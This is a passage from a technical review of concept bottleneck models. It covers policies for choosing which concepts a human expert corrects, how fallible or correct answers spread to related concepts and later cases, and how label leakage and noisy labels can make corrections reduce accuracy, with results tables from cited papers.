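The table shows how IntCEM performed after perfect corrections to a quarter of the concept groups. "Reduced CUB" keeps 7 of the 28 groups. CelebA uses six facial attributes to predict a label that depends on eight. The MNIST-Add task is to predict whether 12 handwritten digits sum to at least 30. The MNIST-Add scores measure ranking quality, where 100 is perfect, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

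| Selection rule | CUB | Reduced CUB | CelebA | MNIST-Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 78.0 | 74.7 | 38.1 | 92.1 |
| Random | 88.5 | 78.3 | 42.3 | 93.8 |
| Fixed order | 89.4 | 79.1 | 48.3 | 95.1 |
| Uncertainty trigger | 93.4 | 82.2 | 50.8 | 94.1 |
| CooP | 94.7 | 82.3 | 50.7 | 93.2 |
| Learned policy | 94.1 | 81.7 | 47.6 | 94.8 |
| Skyline | 99.8 | 90.2 | 62.5 | 99.9 |

Both the choice of questions and IntCEM's training improved accuracy. On CUB, a model with the same architecture but trained without the simulated sessions reached 84.1% with random questions and 89.1% with questions chosen by CooP. IntCEM's training added 4 to 6 points to these figures, and using CooP instead of random questions added 5 to 6.

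The learned policy is less clearly an improvement. It came close to CooP on CUB and took about 40% less time to choose a question, but it was 3 points behind CooP and the plain uncertainty trigger on CelebA. On MNIST-Add, the best practical rule was to ask in a fixed order, and CooP did worse than asking at random. The researchers also trained a version with random questions in its simulated sessions. On CUB, with random questions at test time too, it matched the full model (88.5%), but on CelebA it reached only 33.5%, compared with 42.3% for the full model.

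When the researchers put more weight on imitating Skyline, the CUB model became worse at detecting concepts without help, and its score for ranking them correctly fell from 93.4 to 89.6. They suggest that a model trained to rely more on corrections has less need to be accurate without them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested what happens when every answer is deliberately wrong. A few wrong answers sharply reduced IntCEM's accuracy, and the drop was larger when the learned policy chose the questions than when they were chosen at random. The policy selects concepts that strongly affect the label, so wrong answers about them do more damage. The researchers had expected IntCEM to be more vulnerable than the model trained without simulated sessions, because every answer in those sessions was correct. The test shows that good selection magnifies the effect of errors, but because no real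 expert is wrong every time, it doesn't show how much an ordinary error rate would reduce accuracy.

### Correcting a detector that learned from noisy labels

People also make mistakes when they annotate the training data. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues randomly flipped recorded concept values before training and changed class labels at the same rate. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy on CUB fell from 74.3% to 50.3%, and concept errors caused nearly all of the loss.

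Noise reduced accuracy more than average on about 23% of the concepts. With 20% noise, the detector was right only 66% of the time on these susceptible concepts and 99% of the time on the rest. Correcting the susceptible concepts first worked very well, but identifying them requires a second model trained on clean labels. The researchers instead corrected only the concepts on which the detector's entropy was highest. The table shows CUB accuracy after perfect corrections to 5 or 10 of the 112 concepts.

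| Training labels changed | No corrections | 5 random | 5 most uncertain | 10 random | 10 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

Choosing which concepts to correct helped most at the middle noise level, where five well-chosen corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation recovered the rest, with five corrections raising accuracy to 75.2%. This method favours solutions whose error changes little when the model's parameters shift slightly. At 40% noise, asking about uncertain concepts barely helped. Even correcting all 112 concepts raised accuracy to only 53.1%, because the label predictor had also learned from corrupted data.

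Entropy correlates only loosely with susceptibility, at between 0.30 and 0.41 among the susceptible concepts and close to zero among the others. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which may not be available when data are scarce or highly imbalanced.

Their simulation also assumes that annotators are wrong 20% of the time and the expert is never wrong, although the same kind of person might do both jobs. When the researchers inserted wrong values for randomly chosen concepts, a few errors only slightly reduced the performance of models trained on clean labels. Performance fell much more in models trained on noisy labels, so wrong corrections do the most harm to the detectors that most need correcting.

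### Policies from 2025 and 2026

Recent policies mostly refine these rules. Skirzyński and colleagues divide a question's value by its cost instead of subtracting the cost:

sᵢ = ĉᵢ × (1 − ĉᵢ) × |h₁ − h₀| / costᵢ,

where h₁ and h₀ are the label probabilities after the two possible answers. In the crow example, "black wing" scores 0.122 and "fan-shaped tail" 0.022 when both cost the same. The tail question would come first only if the wing question cost more than about five and a half times as much. In their Sudoku test, questioning stops when the label probability leaves the range in which the model abstains, when no remaining concept would change the label, or when the budget runs out. An easy case therefore does not use up its full allowance.

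*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses concepts that affect the prediction in combination. It replaces the label predictor with small decision trees and ranks clusters of up to three interacting concepts for a person to correct together. The advantage fades after many corrections because some concepts belong to several clusters.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) returns to a fixed order, ranking concepts by how informative they are about the label and how little they repeat one another. The model has separate label predictors for the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on, so a person can stop early and use the predictor for the concepts corrected so far. With 16 concepts corrected, the 16-concept predictor was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for one built for all 112. The paper reports that the ordering cut the corrections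 needed about tenfold compared with unordered baselines.

A policy's results also depend on the model that receives the answers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares random selection, the uncertainty trigger and expected information gain, another name for the expected fall in label uncertainty. With expected information gain, its model averaged 99.3% on CUB over the whole course of correction, against 96.2% for a hard CBM. It also led under random selection, where no model benefits from better questions, so some of its advantage must come from making better use of each answer. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also separates choosing a concept from applying the answer, and tests only random selection and the uncertainty trigger. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting several concepts could raise a standard CBM's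 error under both policies tested, so better selection does not guarantee a benefit.

### Scoring a question whose answer may be wrong

All of these scores measure the value of a question as if the answer will be right. The rules that test both answers use the detector's probability as the chance that the person will say "present". Skirzyński and colleagues define one of their scores this way. If the detector gives "black wing" a calibrated score of 0.2, such a rule sets the chance of the answer "present" at 20%. A birdwatcher who is right 80% of the time would give that answer 32% of the time, and half of those answers would be wrong.

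Asking about "black wing" is much less useful when the birdwatcher is right only 80% of the time. With perfect answers, the expected fall in label uncertainty was 0.176. If the model combines her answer with the detector's score by Bayes' rule, the expected fall is 0.036, about a fifth as much. A policy that ignores her errors would overestimate the benefit of asking and might spend money on questions that are not worth their cost.

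The expert's errors can change the best order of questions if her error rate varies between concepts. By the break-even rule, the value of an answer is the detector's chance of error minus hers. If her error rate is the same for every concept, the most uncertain concept still comes first, and her errors affect only when to stop asking. But suppose the detector scores one concept at 0.5 and the expert is wrong about it 45% of the time, while it scores another at 0.75 and she is wrong about that one 5% of the time. Asking about the first would improve concept accuracy by 5 points and asking about the second would improve it by 20, yet the uncertainty trigger selects the first.

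Such cases are likely when the detector and the person look at the same image. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* illustrates CooP with two bird photographs. In both, CooP asks about the closed wings and about parts in shadow, which are the underside of the tail in one photograph and the upper tail and head in the other. The paper presents these choices as a strength, because the fixed order asks about features that are already visible. The simulation can answer CooP's questions because CUB's processed labels record what is typical of the species. A birdwatcher has no better view than the detector. If she recognises the species, she can answer from memory, but she could also just name the bird. The paper includes no tests with people and calls for evaluation in realistic settings.

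Older work on question-asking systems allowed for mistaken answers. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) identifies birds through a visual version of twenty questions. It multiplies the image classifier's probability for each species by the probability that a user would give the observed answer for that species, so a later answer can still outweigh a mistaken one. Suppose 80% of users say "black wing" when shown a crow and 20% say it when shown the grey-winged species. That answer then raises the probability of crow from 23% to 55%, whereas overwriting the concept in the earlier example raised it to 88%.

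The method assumes that a user's answer depends only on the species, not the photograph, so it does not capture shared difficulty with shadows or closed wings. *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019), a survey, notes that with this method a user who always answered precisely should identify the bird within the first few questions, while variable answers increase the number needed. Without the image classifier, the method still misidentified some birds after the user had answered every question.

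## Making one correction count for other concepts and later cases

If a bird's wing is black, its back is probably black too. But when a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is black, a standard CBM changes only the wing score. It keeps its old score for the back and doesn't use her answer for the next photograph. Getting more out of each answer would help when an expert answers only a few questions. Some methods use a correction to update related concepts in the same photograph, and others store it and apply it again to similar photographs. With either approach, a wrong answer can do more harm because it can also affect those other concepts or photographs.

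### Updating correlated concepts

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) have the detector predict all the concepts jointly. For each image, it produces a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean for each logit and a covariance matrix that describes how much each may vary and which ones tend to vary together. To predict a label, the model draws 100 sets of logits from this distribution, turns each set into 0s and 1s, and averages the resulting label predictions.

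When a person corrects concept i, the mean logit of another concept j moves from μⱼ to

μⱼ + ρ × (σⱼ / σᵢ) × (ηᵢ − μᵢ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two logits, σᵢ and σⱼ are their standard deviations, and ηᵢ is the logit that represents the person's answer. The correction reduces the variance of concept j's logit to 1 − ρ² times its previous value. A matrix version of the formula handles several corrections at once.

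Vandenhirtz and colleagues set ηᵢ to the logit that most favours the person's answer within a 99% confidence region around the detector's mean. For a single correction, this is 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, in the direction of the answer. If the model instead used Koh and colleagues' 95th percentile for "present", a very confident detector's logit might already be above it. The answer "present" would then lower the logit and push related concepts the wrong way.

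Suppose the detector's mean logits are −1.4 for "black wing" and −0.4 for "black back", both with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If an answer about the wing moves its logit by 2.58, the logit for the back moves by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06.

| | Before | "The wing is black" | "The wing is not black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Black back, mean logit | −0.40 | 1.66 | −2.46 |
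| Black back, score at that logit | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Before any correction, the stochastic CBM identified 69.9% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 67.7% for a hard CBM. Its accuracy also rose faster when the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first. The paper plots these results as curves and describes the advantage as clearest after a few corrections. An earlier design that predicts concepts one after another can also use a correction to update other concepts, but it took 15 times as long to make predictions and matched or beat the stochastic CBM only when a person had corrected most concepts.

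The update worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. Its concept values came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When questions were chosen at random, the first corrections improved concept accuracy without a matching improvement in label accuracy. The researchers suspect CLIP's values were too noisy.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the covariance matrix to a finished CBM and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training the added part took about 12 minutes, versus more than two hours for a full stochastic CBM. On CUB, label accuracy averaged over the whole course of correction was 95.5% for the standard CBM, 96.8% with the added part, and 96.7% for the full stochastic model. Training the added part with simulated corrections raised the average to 97.0%. These averages include the long stretch in which most concepts are already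 correct, so they understate the differences after only a few corrections. At first, the full stochastic model did better than the post-hoc model trained without simulated corrections.

### Learning the update from simulated corrections

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small neural network that takes all the concept values after each correction and revises those the person has not answered. Training simulates complete correction sessions. Each step selects a concept based on uncertainty, inserts its recorded value, and penalizes the network for every concept it still gets wrong. The network can be added to a trained CBM or trained together with one.

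The trigger also uses the revised values to select the next question. If the answer about the wing has settled the colour of the back, the next question can be about the beak instead. Revising the concept values reduced the number of questions even when the trigger kept using the original scores, but the reduction was much larger when it used the revised ones.

The table shows roughly how many perfect corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed. On CUB, each correction covers one of the 28 concept groups. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. Concept loss is the error measure used to train the detector.

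| Dataset | Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 93.9% label accuracy | 24 | 16 |
| CUB | concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| AwA2 | 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| AwA2 | concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | 16 |

The 93.9% in the first row is the accuracy this model reaches when every concept is correct. Dividing the area under the accuracy curve by the number of corrections gives an average gain of about 1.8 percentage points on CUB and less than half a point on AwA2. IntCEM, which already receives corrections during training, also benefited. It needed 11 corrections instead of 20 to cut its concept loss to a fifth, though its label accuracy improved less.

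The average gain was also below half a point on CelebA, which the researchers attribute to noisy labels and the small number of concepts, eight facial attributes. The labelling may also matter, because CelebA's attributes are labelled for individual faces, whereas those in CUB and AwA2 are labelled for a whole species or class, so one answer reveals a lot about the others. The savings on CUB may therefore overstate what a birdwatcher would see.

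### When the original answer is wrong

Both methods keep the person's value fixed and revise the other concepts to fit it. In the earlier example, if the birdwatcher mistakes a shadow for a black wing, the score for "black back" rises from 0.40 to 0.84, so her one mistake makes two concepts wrong. A standard CBM would have left the score for the back at 0.40, on the correct side of the threshold.

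The update can also hide the mistake. A score of 0.84 is further from 0.5 than a score of 0.40, so an uncertainty trigger becomes less likely to prompt a question about the back, whose answer might have revealed that something was wrong.

The break-even rule extends to related concepts. Suppose a model simply copied the expert's answer about the wing to the back. If she is wrong with probability e, and the two concepts have the same value in a share s of photographs, the copied value is wrong with probability

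e × s + (1 − e) × (1 − s).

If an expert is wrong 20% of the time and two concepts agree in 90% of photographs, copying her answer from one concept to the other gives the wrong value 26% of the time. Copying therefore improves accuracy on the back only if the detector is wrong about it more than 26% of the time. With a perfect expert, the limit would be 10%. The stochastic and realigned models combine the expert's answer with the detector's evidence, so they don't follow this limit exactly, but a fallible answer is still less useful for a related concept than for the one she was asked about.

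A stochastic CBM could allow for this by adding an error variance v to the corrected concept, which would multiply the shift in related concepts by σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + v). With v = 1 in the example, the score for the back would rise to 0.65 instead of 0.84. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' formula has no such term, and they leave uncertain users to future work. Singhi and colleagues' network might learn to discount doubtful answers if its training included some wrong ones, but every simulated answer is correct. Neither group tests what happens when the person makes a mistake.

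The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues in which models tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts. One model is an energy-based CBM, which represents the image, concepts and label jointly so that a correction can affect related concepts. The table compares its label accuracy with that of a standard CBM after up to three corrections per robot. The corrections come from a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time.

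| Model | No corrections | Perfect corrections | 80%-accurate expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 85.4% | 81.4% |

The expert's mistakes lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in the energy-based model and 5.2 in the standard model, so joint modelling did not appear to make the mistakes more damaging. But even perfect answers lowered the energy-based model's accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that successfully pass on correct answers.

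Among the models compared in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), those that gained more from correct answers also lost more from incorrect ones, which gives some reason to expect a trade-off. Park and colleagues inserted wrong values into standard CBMs, where the errors could not spread to other concepts, so their test does not establish whether there is such a trade-off.

### Limiting how far a correction spreads

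Several newer models restrict which concepts a correction can change. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) passes a correction only from causes to their effects. The paper argues that a stochastic CBM can also change concepts linked to the corrected one only by a spurious correlation. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), corrections move from parent concepts to their children through learned rules, and a person can forbid particular links during training.

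*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses a hierarchy, so suppressing a general concept suppresses the more specific ones below it. In simulated corrections of misclassified images, this fixed 19% more predictions than a comparison model without the hierarchy. In such models, a wrong answer about a concept also affects every concept below it, so mistakes about general concepts affect more concepts than mistakes about the most specific ones.

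In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add 20 unnamed variables to the normal distribution to capture information that the concept list leaves out. A correction updates these variables along with the named concepts. In tests with only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and 9 of AwA2's 85, they report that the model predicted labels more accurately than competing models and that corrections remained effective. A wrong correction would also shift the unnamed variables, and a person would find that shift hard to notice because the variables have no defined meaning.

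Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, try to stop unreliable values from spreading. Their model learns which concepts tend to occur together, imply one another or exclude one another. It then gives each concept a weight that determines how much it can influence the rest:

(1 − u) × sigmoid(b − γ × v).

Here u is the concept's uncertainty, v measures how strongly it conflicts with evidence from its more reliable neighbours, and b and γ are learned numbers. The sigmoid function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A concept therefore loses influence if it is uncertain or contradicts well-supported evidence. A person can also mark a concept as unreliable without supplying a value. This would suit a birdwatcher who cannot see the tail but doubts the detector's prediction about it.

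Sui and colleagues report that the model recovered concepts and labels better when some concept values were missing or reversed. During training, however, they set the uncertainty of every reversed value to 1, which removes that value's influence, so the model learns from errors that are already marked. An expert who is confidently wrong doesn't mark her answer as uncertain, and only the disagreement term could limit its effect.

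### Reusing a correction in later cases

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add two memories to a CBM. One stores cases the model got wrong, and the other stores the corrections a person made to them. The concept bottleneck memory model works as follows:

1. When the label is wrong and concept accuracy is below a set threshold, the model stores the image's encoding in the mistake memory. The encoding is the list of numbers that enters the detector's last layer.
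2. When a person corrects the case, the model stores the new concept values in the correction memory and links them to the encoding.
3. For each new image, it measures the Euclidean distance between the new encoding and every stored one.
4. If the nearest stored mistake is within a distance t, the model applies the linked correction and runs the label predictor again. Otherwise it makes its usual prediction.

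The distance t must be large enough to include cases where a correction would help, but not so large that corrections are applied to images they don't fit. The researchers choose the largest t that does not lower label accuracy. To find it, they fill the memories with mistakes from the validation images, attach the recorded concept values, and try different distances on the training images.

They compared the memory model with an unchanged CBM and with a CBM trained further on the same corrected images. On CUB, they filled the memory with mistakes from the test photographs, then tested on copies altered by blurring, noise, colour changes and blacked-out areas. In the other three tasks, the models predict whether a digit is odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. For one task, the researchers removed 95% of the nines from the training data. In another, the digits' colours were a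 misleading clue. In the last, they tested a model trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers. All figures are label accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns cover only the images to which the memory model applied a stored correction.

| Task | CBM | CBM trained further | Memory model | Matched images: CBM | Matched images: memory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, altered copies | 64.8 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
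| Digits, few nines | 91.2 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 22.5 | 93.7 |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6 | 88.1 | 74.9 | 20.1 | 85.9 |
| House numbers | 51.0 | – | 57.3 | 39.9 | 60.8 |

The memory greatly improved accuracy on the CUB images it matched, but overall accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, which means that it matched only about 5% of the photographs. Further training did better than the memory on CUB and on the digits with misleading colours. Steinmann and colleagues argue that the memory takes fewer resources to update and is easier to inspect, and that the two approaches can complement each other.

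The CUB test is also favourable because an altered photograph shows the same bird in the same pose as the original in memory, so it matches the original much more closely than a new photograph of another bird would. The gain on CUB grew roughly in proportion to the number of stored corrections. On the two handwritten-digit tasks, a quarter of the corrections was enough for an improvement, because the model kept making the same kind of mistake.

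### Using past mistakes to decide when to ask

The mistake memory can also flag a new image for a person to check when at least k stored mistakes lie within the distance threshold. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with flagging images whose predicted labels had low confidence. They measured how well each method ranked wrong predictions above right ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

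On ordinary CUB photographs, the memory scored 84.8 and label confidence 83.7. The gap widened, to 85.1 against 77.4, when the researchers added a coloured patch that gave away the species to each training photograph and tested without the patches. A model that relies on such a clue can be confident and wrong, but the memory detects images that resemble the model's earlier failures. It had a few photographs without patches to learn from.

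The researchers then simulated perfect corrections of the flagged images. On CUB, this achieved 75.5% of the possible improvement in label accuracy, compared with 70.1% when they flagged images by label confidence and 34.3% when they flagged them at random. When the expected-change rule chose the questions, correcting 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing.

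### Replaying a wrong correction

Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, and their main experiments include no wrong corrections. They warn that a malicious user could add false corrections to the memory, but an honest mistake would have the same effect, because the model would apply it to every sufficiently similar image.

When a model reuses a stored correction, it also repeats any mistake in it. If one in ten stored corrections is wrong and the model applies each to 20 later photographs, about one in ten of the reused corrections is still wrong, but the errors come in groups of 20 similar cases. In a clinic, the model could repeat one radiologist's misreading for every patient with a similar X-ray. A stored correction may also contain many answers. If it covers all 28 CUB groups and the expert is wrong about each group 5% of the time, there is a 76% chance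 that it contains at least one mistake.

The harm from wrong stored corrections depends on how accurate the model would be without the memory. Suppose 20% of the stored corrections are wrong and each of these produces a wrong label. Accuracy on the matched CUB images would fall from 88.7% to about 71%, still far above the 5% without the memory. On the matched house numbers, it would fall from 60.8% to about 49%, compared with 39.9% without the memory, erasing most of the gain.

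The memory stores each correction explicitly, so someone who discovers a wrong one can delete it, whereas further training mixes its effect into the model's parameters. Steinmann and colleagues also suggest combining corrections from several similar mistakes instead of copying the nearest one. If each correction is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three would be wrong about 10% of the time. The vote would help less if the same kind of shadow had misled the expert in all three photographs.

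## When a correct answer still makes the prediction worse

If a radiologist corrects a concept and the model's grade gets worse, she can't tell from that case whether she misread the X-ray or the model mishandled a correct value. Researchers can separate the two causes by entering only true values. Even then, one worse prediction doesn't prove the model mishandled the correction, because two errors sometimes cancel out and correcting one leaves the other. In the earlier majority-vote example, a perfect correction of the weak concept raises label accuracy overall, but lowers it from 88.2% to 81% in cases where that concept's true value differs from the other two.

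A fall in average accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem. A label predictor that kept all its information and used it ideally could not do worse on average after learning one more true fact. If true answers lower average accuracy, as they did for the energy-based model in the robot experiment, the correction must have removed useful information or the label predictor must be using the answer badly. That conclusion depends, though, on what the researchers counted as true.

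### "Not visible" recorded as "absent"

Shin and colleagues selected the CUB photographs on which the detector had every concept right, so there were no mistakes to correct. The label error still kept rising as they corrected more concepts, to more than seven times its starting value, when it should have stayed the same.

The cause was a common data preparation step that enters 0 for any concept the annotator could not judge. If a black tern's wing is hidden, "black wing" becomes 0, even though black terns have black wings. A few such zeros can greatly increase the label error. In a separate measurement on CUB, a single wrong concept raised it by 25%.

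The annotator in this example correctly reports that the wing isn't visible, but the answer is recorded as a false "no". A form that accepts only "present" or "absent" would introduce the same error even with a careful birdwatcher. Keeping the detector's score whenever the person can't judge a concept would avoid this problem. The CheXpert simulation described earlier carries the same risk because it changes uncertain findings to "absent".

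### True of the species, false of the photograph

CUB's concept labels are set by majority vote, so they can be wrong for birds that look different from most of their species. Most of the black terns in CUB have black underparts and some have white ones, but after the vote all of them are labeled "black". Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to identify a white-bellied tern correctly when the detector wrongly scores its underparts as black, and can misidentify it when the detector correctly scores them as white. Correction reduces the error for these birds only when it changes the value to black. A birdwatcher who truthfully reports white underparts can therefore make the prediction worse, and a simulation would count her answer as wrong.

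The researchers warn that the same practice could be unfair to people. If most physicians in a dataset are white, a majority vote labels them all as white. A model that predicts occupation might then recognise an Asian person as a physician only if it first gets their race wrong.

Without the vote, neither random corrections nor those chosen by the uncertainty trigger reduced the label error on CUB. Even the unattainable rule that always corrects the detector's largest error helped less than before, and the error began to rise again after about 10 corrections. Crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs are noisy, so some of the inserted values were probably false. Birds of one species also differ from each other, which makes each concept weaker evidence about the species. In artificial data where every recorded concept value was true of its case, more variation within a class raised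 the error both before and after correction. The harm from these two sources cannot be separated in the CUB test.

### Concepts missing from the list

When the list leaves out concepts that matter, correct answers can still help, but the improvement stops early. Shin and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 concepts and hid some of them from the model. Correction reduced the label error to zero when no concepts were hidden, but left an error of about 13% when half were hidden.

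The design of the data explains this figure. The 100 classes came in pairs, and the two classes in a pair differed in only two concepts. Hiding half the concepts at random hides both of these for about a quarter of the pairs. The model then has to guess between the two classes and is wrong half the time, which gives an error of 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Experts can't lower this error by answering more questions about the remaining concepts.

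This limits how much correction can help. Correction makes predictions worse when the model has learned another way to get the missing information and the correction removes it.

### How leakage turns a right answer into a wrong label

Crows and jackdaws both have black wings, but a jackdaw has a grey neck. Imagine a CBM that distinguishes them using "black wing" as its only relevant concept. The jackdaw's grey feathers near the wing slightly lower the "black wing" score, so crows typically score 0.95 and jackdaws 0.75. A label predictor trained on these scores can learn to use the difference. Suppose it computes 20 × score − 17, and a positive result favours the crow.

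| Photograph | Detector's score | Probability of crow | After the true answer "black wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.95 | 88% | 95% |
| Jackdaw | 0.75 | 12% | 95% |

Before correction, the model gets both birds right. The birdwatcher then correctly confirms that each has black wings. Both wing-color scores become 1, and the model calls both birds crows. If the two species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

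An independently trained label predictor would have learned from the recorded values, which are 1 for both species. It could only guess between them, so its accuracy would be 50% before and after the correction. Independent training avoids the harm in this example because the model never had the extra accuracy that the correction removes.

On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, whichever rule they used to choose the concepts. In joint training, they tried four weights on the concept error, from 0.01 to 5, and corrections did not reduce the label error with any of them. The jointly trained model already had a low error before correction. The researchers suspect that the 22 concepts are too few and that replacing scores with 0s and 1s erased leaked information. This explanation is likely but not established, because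 they did not measure the leakage.

### Repairs and breakages in the same test

Average accuracy can hide how many correct predictions become wrong after a correction. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted these separately from the wrong predictions that corrections fixed. Their model scores an image on a list of concepts, scores the name of each possible class on the same list, and picks the class that matches best. Each prediction uses only the five concepts that contribute most to the match.

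The researchers tried several ways of entering the concepts marked as present in each image. The gentlest raised the score of each such concept by a fixed amount and left the others as they were. The harshest replaced all 370 scores with 1s and 0s. These are the results on CUB:

| Change to the scores | Accuracy | Wrong predictions repaired | Right predictions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
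| Small increase | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Increase twice as large | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Increase four times as large | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| All scores replaced by 1 or 0 | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

The small increase corrected about 827 of the 5,790 test predictions but made about 439 correct ones wrong. Stronger changes corrected hardly any more errors and made many more correct predictions wrong. When the researchers shuffled which concept each mark referred to, accuracy fell to 53.54%, so the benefit of the small increase depended on what the concepts mean.

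These rates lead to another break-even rule. If corrections repair a share r of wrong predictions and break a share b of right ones, they help only where the model's accuracy is below

r / (r + b).

The small increase lowers overall accuracy when the model is already right on more than about 86% of the images, or 0.6067 / (0.6067 + 0.0992). For full replacement, the limit is about 58%. If the rates were the same for every kind of image, the small increase would lower accuracy by about 6 points on images the model already gets right 95% of the time. Corrections are probably less likely to make a confident prediction wrong, so the real loss may be smaller, but the calculation supports correcting the least certain predictions first.

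The marks came from an automatic object detector, and some breakages may be due to its mistakes. In an audit of 453 concept-image pairs, people agreed with 90.7% of the detector's "present" marks they checked. They also saw 72.9% of a sample of concepts that the model scored highly but the detector had never checked for. Full replacement sets all such concepts to 0, which repeats the "not visible" problem. It also discards the strength of each score and gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

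The good results may also be too optimistic. The researchers labelled the training images by asking the detector only about concepts that a language model had listed for each image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels partly reveal the correct species.

### When the image is unlike the training data

In both IntCEM and the concept embedding model (CEM) that it extends, leaked information remains after a correction, because both of the lists that can represent a concept are computed from the image. This works well on familiar images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, show that it can fail on noisy ones, because the lists are then abnormal too and a correction can only choose between them. They call this leakage poisoning.

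The tests added salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels in an image to extreme values. On CIFAR-10, with every concept corrected, a CEM classified 90.6% of clean images correctly but only 75.3% of noisy ones. A standard CBM reached 89.3% on both, because correcting all its concepts replaces the label predictor's entire input with 0s and 1s, so the noise can't affect the prediction.

The researchers propose a minimum standard for correction. After a person has supplied some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that uses only those values and not the image. On CIFAR-10, their approximation of that classifier reached 90.9% accuracy with all concepts known. The CEM would therefore have been about 16 points more accurate on noisy images if it had ignored the images and used only the concept values.

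Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed lists that are the same for every image, then adds an adjustment computed from the image. It multiplies the adjustment by

1 − H(ĉᵢ),

where H is the entropy of the detector's score, measured so that it runs from 0 to 1. At a score of 0.95, the adjustment keeps about 71% of its strength. At 0.5, it disappears, and a correction inserts a fixed list that the noise cannot affect. Training also penalises wrong labels when the model uses only the fixed lists and the true concepts, and it randomly drops adjustments so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

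On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy before correction was at worst about 2 points below that of the best competing concept model. The models differed much more on noisy images. When MixCEM was given a random tenth of AwA2's concepts, correcting all of those concepts raised its accuracy on noisy images from 16.7% to 83.7%, still below the 98.0% it reached on clean images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM on this task. On CIFAR-10, MixCEM did not meet the minimum standard, which the researchers attribute to noisy concept labels.

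The remedy relies on the detector having low confidence when an image is unusual. If the detector were wrong with high confidence, it would let most of the adjustment through. The noise also doesn't affect the simulated expert, whereas a real expert has to look at the same noisy image. The researchers acknowledge that MixCEM may not block the poisoning when the image is so poor that an expert cannot judge a concept.

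Even when the concept values are right, the label predictor may combine them badly. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) tested perfect corrections on images mixed with 10% random noise. Their models choose among a few formulas for turning concepts into a label. In one task, a pendulum's horizontal position is 8 × sin(angle) + 10. A model that searched for formulas recovered this one, and its error fell to nearly zero as more concepts were corrected. A straight-line formula would give wrong positions for many angles, however accurately a person measured the angle.

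A rule that requires every listed concept to be right fails if any one of them is wrong, like the Sudoku check described earlier. If two concepts are wrong, correcting one doesn't help until someone corrects the other. De Santis and colleagues found that models limited to such rules had close to 100% error on CUB.

### Removing leakage or training around it

One response to these failures is to limit what concept scores can reveal about the image. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, do this by adding a term to training. In their notation, X is the image, Z the network's internal representation of it, C the concepts and Y the label. Training maximises

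I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C),

where I measures the information that two quantities share. The first two terms keep the concepts predictable from the image and useful for the label. The last discourages the scores from carrying other details of the image, and β sets how strongly.

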